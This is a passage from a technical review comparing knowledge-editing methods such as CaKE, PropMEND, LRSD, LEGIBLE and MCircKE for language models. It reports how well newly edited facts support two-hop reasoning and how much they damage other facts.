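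### Adding practice questions

Deductive Closure Training (2024), an early method of the first kind, prompts a language model for a fact's consequences and trains on them. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) object in *PropMEND* that such methods need a lot of extra data for every new fact.

Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) designed the practice questions in *CaKE* around two kinds of failure they found in two-hop reasoning. In the first, Llama 3 8B could never use a given bridge entity for a given second step. They could detect the bridge at the last token in only 17.7% of these cases, compared with 67.8% for questions the model got right. In the second, the model failed on one description of the bridge but succeeded on another. They could detect the bridge in 59.8% of these cases, but its representation was apparently too weak to trigger the second step.

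CaKE trains a model on paraphrases of the new fact and on two kinds of practice question, using LoRA and the ordinary loss. Suppose an edit makes someone a citizen of Japan. In the first kind of question, this person wears green while two others wear red and blue, and the model has to give the citizenship of the person in green. It must work out who that is before it can retrieve the fact, so the fact has to be available in later layers. In the second kind, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model has to give the page that mentions the person's country. It must retrieve Japan early enough to look up the page. The colours and page numbers are arbitrary so that the practice questions don't give away the answers to the test.

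On MQUAKE's multi-hop questions, CaKE scored 63.1% with Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 25.9% for LoRA trained on the plain facts. But the LoRA model answered only 36.5% of the individual steps correctly, against 90.3% for CaKE, so much of the gap probably comes from facts the LoRA model never learned. With Llama 3 70B, both methods got over 90% of the individual steps right, and the multi-hop scores were closer, at 63.3% for CaKE and 50.2% for LoRA.

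To make ordinary fine-tuning a stronger baseline, Shi trained on six paraphrases of each fact. On the 213 questions in which the new object is the bridge, CaKE scored 27% with Qwen2.5 7B and fine-tuning scored 30%. CaKE did slightly better across all two-hop questions, most of which have the new object as their answer. Shi found that CaKE's gains came entirely from questions whose answers already appeared in its training text. So the practice questions seem to have helped the model give the new object as an answer but not reason from it.

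### Distilling answers from a model that can see the fact

In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its own practice questions before it is edited. An external model first writes a short story that explains the new fact. The unedited model then recalls related facts and combines them with the new one to form questions. If an edit makes Robert Sterling the CEO of McDonald's, for example, one question could be "What is the slogan of the company Robert Sterling leads?" A filter removes questions that don't need the new fact.

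A copy of the model with the story in its prompt, the teacher, answers each question. The student, which usually doesn't see the story, learns to match the teacher's probabilities:

L = KL( P_teacher(response | story, question) ‖ P_student(response | question) )

The response can be the answer alone or the teacher's written reasoning followed by the answer. Gao and colleagues also ran the same procedure with questions that ask for the new fact directly, which isolates the effect of the multi-hop questions. These are the scores for Qwen3 32B on MQUAKE's multi-hop questions:

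| Training | Model answers directly | Model writes out its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 23.7% | 27.1% |
| Distillation on direct questions, answers only | 36.0% | 41.8% |
| Distillation on multi-hop questions, answers only | 89.0% | 43.6% |
| Distillation on direct questions, with reasoning | not reported | 60.8% |
| Distillation on multi-hop questions, with reasoning | not reported | 83.0% |

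The multi-hop questions make a large difference. The fall from 89.0% to 43.6% is strange, though, because writing out the steps usually helps. Gao and colleagues attribute it to the implausible edits in MQUAKE. In one output, the model recalled an edited marriage correctly, called it fictional, and reverted to what it had learned before the edit. Written reasoning helped with more realistic edits, such as a new chief executive. On questions that combined two or three new facts, the model trained on answers alone scored 71.9% answering directly and 99.0% writing out its reasoning.

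The story matters for a similar reason. When the teacher was given only a statement of the fact, it sometimes described the fact in its reasoning as a claim by the user that conflicted with reality. A student trained on such reasoning learned to treat the fact as a temporary assumption.

Shi tried a version of this method with about five self-written questions per edit. It scored 34% on the 213 bridge questions with Qwen2.5 7B, only slightly above fine-tuning. The two results are hard to fully reconcile. Gao and colleagues used a much larger model and a story for each fact, and their score covers all of MQUAKE's multi-hop questions, including those whose answer is the new object. Some of their training questions may also have combined the same facts as the test questions. Their score hardly changed when they reworded the test questions (82.8% for the model trained on reasoning), but this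 doesn't rule out that overlap, because the reworded questions still combine the same facts.

A related method, BRACE, adds shared descriptions to the bridge entity throughout the training text. For example, it puts "the Japanese automotive manufacturer" before "Toyota". BRACE scored 36% in Shi's comparison.

### Learning how to make an update

PropMEND builds on MEND, which edits a model using a network that modifies gradients (a hypernetwork). PropMEND keeps this network but trains it so that the edited model can answer questions about a new fact's consequences, rather than just paraphrases of the fact. These practice questions are needed only to train the network, so adding a new fact later doesn't require writing questions about it.

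Each training example for the hypernetwork contains a fact f and P such questions. The procedure computes the gradient of −log P(f), passes it through the hypernetwork, and applies the result to the original weights W to obtain edited weights W̃. It then adjusts the hypernetwork to reduce

L = −(c/P) Σ log P_W̃(aᵢ | qᵢ) + KL( P_W(· | x) ‖ P_W̃(· | x) )

The first term rewards the edited model for giving the answer aᵢ to each question qᵢ. The second penalises changes to its predictions after an unrelated prompt x, and c sets the balance between the two terms. Once the hypernetwork is trained, a developer can edit the model using only the text of a new fact.

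Liu and colleagues first tested PropMEND on RippleEdits with Llama 3.2 1B. They separated out questions whose answers appear word for word in the edit sentence, because a model can answer these by copying. On the remaining questions, which ask about consequences of the edit, PropMEND scored 22.4%, compared with 9.2% before the edit, 12.7% for MEMIT and 7.8% for continued training of all the weights. Putting the fact in the prompt also gave 22.4%. Both scores are low, partly because many questions concern obscure entities that such a small model knows little about.

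They therefore built a second dataset, Controlled RippleEdit, in which invented people and companies have links to well-known entities. One text states that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. The model then has to name the currency of the country where he was born. The hypernetwork trained on 4,000 texts of this kind, and some tests used real-world entities or second-step relations (such as currency) that were missing from its training. These are the results for Qwen2.5 1.5B:

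| Test questions | Before the edit | Continued training | PropMEND | Larger PropMEND | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar entities and relations | 8.0% | 12.0% | 64.0% | 98.5% | 63.1% |
| New entities | 6.8% | 9.6% | 34.7% | 42.2% | 59.4% |
| New relations | 10.5% | 12.0% | 33.3% | 42.9% | 58.6% |
| New entities and relations | 9.1% | 11.2% | 17.7% | 17.8% | 51.9% |

The larger version used 30,000 training texts and a hypernetwork with about 20 times as many parameters. It was almost perfect on familiar material but no better when both the entities and the relations were new, so much of what the hypernetwork learns seems specific to the entities and relations it was trained on. The model itself answered about half of the hardest questions correctly when the fact was in the prompt, so missing knowledge about the second step can't explain most of the failures.

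Two further experiments, with a version that edits only five layers, help explain the gain. When Liu and colleagues replaced the questions about consequences with paraphrases, the score on familiar material fell from 56.7% to 10.6%. When they instead moved the edit from layers 18–22 to the top five layers, the score fell to 41.2%, as one would expect if the new fact has to appear early enough for later layers to use it.

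PropMEND's larger hypernetwork has 3.4 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model it edits. Liu and colleagues tested only one edit at a time, and in a preliminary check, the edited models tended to write worse long answers.

### Setting a target for the hidden state

Practice questions influence the bridge's hidden state only indirectly, through the final answer. A loss can also act on that state itself. Balesni and colleagues tried two such losses. Let h be the state at the end of a phrase that describes the bridge, such as "Zara's favourite city", and let o be the entity it refers to:

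L_embed = 1 − cos(h, E(o))

L_logit = −log P(o | h)

E(o) is the input embedding of the entity's name, the vector the model starts from when it processes the name. P(o | h) is the probability the name would get if the model's output layer were applied directly to h. The first loss therefore pulls h towards the name's input embedding, and the second pulls it towards a state from which the output layer would predict the name.

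Shi tested both losses on Balesni and colleagues' benchmark, which links fictional people to real entities and then asks about those entities. With Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning and the embedding loss each scored 17%, and the logit loss scored 22%. The model scored 67% when the question named the real entity, so both losses left most of the gap.

Dai and colleagues chose a target from inside the model. Self-patching had shown that moving an entity's state between layers could often correct a two-hop answer, so they designed a loss that makes a middle layer resemble a later one. They call it layer-wise representation self-distillation (LRSD). For a training question p with answer y, whose subject has the tokens T, the full loss is

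L = −log P(y | p) + λ · (1/|T|) Σ ‖h(i, m) − sg[h(i, u)]‖² / ‖h(i, u)‖²

where the sum covers each token i in T. The first term is the ordinary loss on the answer. The second measures the distance between the subject's state at layer m, halfway up the network, and its state at layer u, three quarters of the way up. The operator sg (stop-gradient) treats the later state as fixed, so this term trains only the layers up to m. Dividing by the squared length of the later state keeps the scale similar across layers and models, and λ sets the weight of the term. LRSD needs no two-hop questions.

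Dai and colleagues trained four models on 1,000 facts each and tested two-hop questions that combined pairs of these facts:

| Model | Fine-tuning | LRSD, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.2% | 15.7% |

The models still recalled about 98% of the individual facts. In Qwen2.5 3B, applying the loss just before the subject's tokens gave no gain, and aligning two late layers gave only a small one. These controls suggest that position and layer choice both matter.

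It is less clear that LRSD works by bringing information from later layers down to the middle layers. In the same pilot experiments, pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 raised the score to 15.3%, but doing the reverse raised it to 15.9%. The benefit may come partly from making the subject's state more similar across layers, regardless of direction. With λ = 1, the relative distance between the states at the two layers fell from 0.34–0.71 before training to about 0.001, so the layers in between had almost stopped changing the subject's state.

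### Matching how the model reads the new entity

Shi's method, LEGIBLE, uses the original model's state when it reads the new entity's name. Shi restored two-hop answers by inserting the same kind of state by hand.

Suppose again that an edit makes person s a citizen of Japan. LEGIBLE takes a phrase that describes the bridge, d(s), such as "the country of citizenship of s", and records the edited model's state at its last token, hₜ(d(s)), where t is a chosen layer. The target, eₜ(o), is the original model's state at "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan", at the same layer. The first new term is the relative distance between them:

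L_read = ‖hₜ(d(s)) − eₜ(o)‖² / ‖eₜ(o)‖²

Used alone, this term could teach the model that everyone is Japanese. The second term therefore holds the corresponding state still for a few other subjects s′ of the same relation:

L_keep = (1/|S′|) Σ ‖hₜ(d(s′)) − h⁰ₜ(d(s′))‖² / ‖h⁰ₜ(d(s′))‖²

Here S′ is the set of other subjects, three for each edit, and h⁰ is the original model's state. The full loss adds both terms to the ordinary loss on the edit sentence and its paraphrases:

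L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep)

with w = 3. The layer t is the end of the reading window, layer 24 in Qwen2.5 7B. Aligning the states at layer 10 instead worked less well, because the bridge's state drifted away from the target again in the layers above.

The model being edited writes the descriptive phrases, four for each relation, and each must end in a name or a noun. In early trials, phrases such as "the continent where s is located" pulled the word "located" towards the new entity, and the model then sometimes answered "located".

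### Comparing the methods on the same questions

Shi trained most of these methods on the same edits. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 7B and includes AlphaEdit as an example of an edit aimed at the subject. "Neighbours" are facts with the same relation but a different subject. The last two columns count only facts the model knew before the edit.

| Method | 213 bridge questions | All two-hop questions | Neighbours unchanged | Unrelated facts unchanged |
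|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 71% | 42% | 83% |
| CaKE | 27% | 75% | 39% | 82% |
| Self-distillation | 34% | 70% | 43% | 79% |
| Embedding loss | 26% | 64% | 31% | 75% |
| Logit loss | 29% | 72% | 41% | 82% |
| LRSD | 23% | 74% | 16% | 55% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 83% | 66% | 92% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 19% | 98% | 99% |
| Unedited model, original facts | 54% | – | – | – |

LEGIBLE scored much higher on the bridge questions, and the gap was similar in Llama 3 8B (62%, against 30% for fine-tuning) and Qwen3 8B (63% against 30%). The gap remained in a larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, where fine-tuning scored 38%, CaKE 42% and LEGIBLE 78%.

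The scoring is somewhat generous, because an answer counts if the right name appears anywhere in a short output, and the model gets two versions of each question. Under a stricter rule that rejects outputs naming the bridge or the old answer, LEGIBLE scored 50%, the unedited model 35% and fine-tuning 15%. Overlap between the training phrases and the test questions doesn't explain the result either. LEGIBLE scored 75% on the quarter or so of test questions that contained a training phrase word for word, and 69% on the rest.

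A newly taught fact works better than one the model already knew, possibly because the edited questions have different answers that are easier to guess. To check, Shi used LEGIBLE to retrain the model on the original, true facts. This raised its score on the original questions from 54% to 67% under a somewhat different scoring method, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 46%. So at least part of the advantage is real, and some facts from pretraining apparently also have a form that suits direct recall better than further reasoning.

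The table doesn't include PropMEND, but Shi tested LEGIBLE on Controlled RippleEdit with Qwen2.5 7B. Accuracy rose from 8% to 34% on familiar material and from 4% to 21% on an out-of-domain test. PropMEND reached 64% on familiar material, but with a different model and after training on thousands of similar texts, whereas LEGIBLE had no multi-hop training.

### Changing only the target

LEGIBLE differs from the lens losses in its target, but also in how it measures the mismatch and in its term for other subjects. Shi therefore kept everything in LEGIBLE the same except the vector that the bridge's state has to match. These are the scores on the 213 questions across the three 7–8 billion parameter models:

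| Target for the bridge's state | Score |
|---|---|
| State when the original model reads the new entity | 62–71% |
| State when the original model is about to repeat the new entity's name | 49–67% |
| State at the bridge when the new fact is in the prompt | 25–32% |
| Input embedding of the new entity | 25–27% |
| Output embedding of the new entity | 22–23% |
| State when the original model reads an unrelated entity | 15–23% |

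The output embedding is the direction that raises the new entity's score at the output layer. Pulling the bridge towards it gave about 22%, worse than fine-tuning with no target. This is strong evidence that a hidden state can raise the right word's score without being useful for a second step. Damage may explain part of the low result, because a hidden state at layer 24 wouldn't normally point straight along an output embedding.

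The second row shows that in Qwen2.5, the model's state when it is about to copy a name it has just read works nearly as well as the usual target. That state favours the name as output but also carries information from reading it. The result rules out a simple conflict between producing a name and reasoning from it.

The third row is relevant to self-distillation. A teacher with the new fact in its prompt can usually reason from the fact, but its hidden state at the bridge is a poor training target. The teacher may be retrieving the new entity from the prompt by attention instead of representing it at the bridge. This doesn't refute Gao and colleagues' results, because their method matches the teacher's output, not its hidden states.

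### Why LRSD helps in one study and not in the other

LRSD nearly doubled two-hop accuracy in Qwen models in Dai and colleagues' tests but did worse than fine-tuning in Shi's. The most important difference is probably that Dai and colleagues taught the model both facts in every chain, while Shi taught it only one and relied on pretraining for the other.

This makes Shi's test much more sensitive to damage. After training with LRSD, Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered only 55% of the unrelated questions it could answer before, and Llama 3 8B only 7%. A model that has lost that much can't complete many second steps that rely on its old knowledge. Dai and colleagues tested only facts from the training set, so the same damage would hardly have affected their scores.

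Teaching both facts also lets LRSD act on the bridge entity. In the LRSD example, the bridge is the protein IGFBP3, which is the answer to one training question and the subject of another. The loss applies to each question's subject, so it changes how the model processes IGFBP3 as well as the entity at the start of the chain. In Shi's test, no training question had the bridge as its subject.

The studies also used different amounts of text. Dai and colleagues trained on 1,000 facts together, while Shi trained a separate adapter for each edit on a handful of sentences. Training on so little text could make it easier for a strong extra loss to distort the model. Nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time. The two findings also differ less than they seem to, because even the best LRSD model in Dai and colleagues' tests failed on more than 80% of the two-hop questions.

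### Restricting which weights can change

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, keep the ordinary training data but limit where training can act. Their method, MCircKE, treats the model as a graph in which attention heads and MLPs pass information along edges. To find the edges that matter for a two-hop question, it compares two prompts, for example one about the head of state of Fernando Santos's country and one about Lionel Messi's. The score of an edge e is

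φ(e) = (x_clean − x_corrupt) × (average gradient of the loss with respect to xₑ)

where xₑ is the signal on the edge, x_clean and x_corrupt are its values for the two prompts, and the average covers several steps between them. The edges with the largest scores, positive or negative, form a circuit (4,000 edges in GPT-2 Large). LoRA then trains only the components in that circuit on the new fact.

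On MQUAKE's multi-hop questions, MCircKE scored 50.4% and CaKE 35.0% with GPT-2 Large. With Qwen2.5 7B, MCircKE scored 46.2% and CaKE 35.4%. A separate test on 1,000 cases with GPT-2 Large compared different choices of components. The selected circuit scored 67.7%, the whole network 39.3%, the MLPs alone 26.0%, and a random set of edges 15.1%.

MCircKE finds the circuit using prompts that chain together the original facts in each MQUAKE case, so the circuit may already suit the second step that the test asks for. But a developer who edits a fact usually doesn't know which later questions will depend on it.

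Zhao and colleagues also found that the new bridge entity's median rank in the final layer improved from 1,072 to 34 after editing. They take this as evidence that the fact has become part of the model's intermediate reasoning. But the rank measures how readily the final layer's state would produce the entity's name. Shi's experiment with the output embedding shows that producing the name readily is not enough for the model to use the entity in a second reasoning step.

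The comparison on the 213 questions did not include MCircKE, and scores from different papers are a poor substitute. On the same version of MQUAKE with Qwen2.5 7B, CaKE scored 63.1% and ROME 8.8% in the CaKE paper, but Zhao and colleagues measured 35.4% for CaKE and 39.0% for ROME.

### What happens to other facts

Most of these methods change far more than the intended fact. In Shi's tests, fine-tuning, CaKE and self-distillation each left fewer than half of neighbouring facts intact. General benchmarks don't detect this. Yao and colleagues report that CaKE lowered Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than one percentage point, but in Shi's comparison the same model kept only 25% of its neighbouring facts. Zhao and colleagues checked MCircKE on MMLU and a common-sense test, and scores moved by at most a quarter of a point, but its effect on neighbouring facts is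 unknown.

Training that makes a new fact more usable doesn't have to do more damage to neighbouring facts. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on MQUAKE, the model answered 96.5% of neighbouring facts correctly before editing. It kept 83.3% after distillation on multi-hop questions and 61.2% after distillation on direct questions. Multi-hop questions may preserve more because answering them requires existing knowledge, so the model practises keeping it.

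LEGIBLE protects neighbours mainly through L_keep. In an early version with hand-written phrases, adding this term raised the share of neighbours left intact from 32% to 47% in Qwen2.5 and from 8% to 30% in Llama 3, with little effect on two-hop accuracy. In a later test on 100 cases, using 30 other subjects instead of three raised the share left intact from 64% to 80%. AlphaEdit still leaves far more intact, at 98%, but its failures on unnamed subjects limit its accuracy to 19% across all two-hop questions.

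### Other names for the subject

None of these methods has a clear result for aliases. PropMEND comes closest, because the RippleEdits questions used to train and test its hypernetwork include some that call the subject by another name. The answer to such a question is the new object, which appears word for word in the edit sentence. On all questions about consequences whose answers appear there word for word, PropMEND scored 75.7% and continued training scored 76.0%. These scores show no advantage for PropMEND on aliases, but they also cover other kinds of question, which could hide one.

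Shi tested only 25 to 40 RippleEdits questions per model, each describing the subject without naming it. Depending on the model, accuracy was 76–95% with LEGIBLE, 76–80% with fine-tuning and 80–100% with CaKE. The correct answer was always the new object, so a model that had simply become more likely to produce that object would also do well.

LEGIBLE's phrases use a single name for each subject, so its edits may miss an alias for the same reason ROME's do. A developer could add known aliases to the phrases, but would then need a name not used in training to test whether the edit had reached the entity itself.
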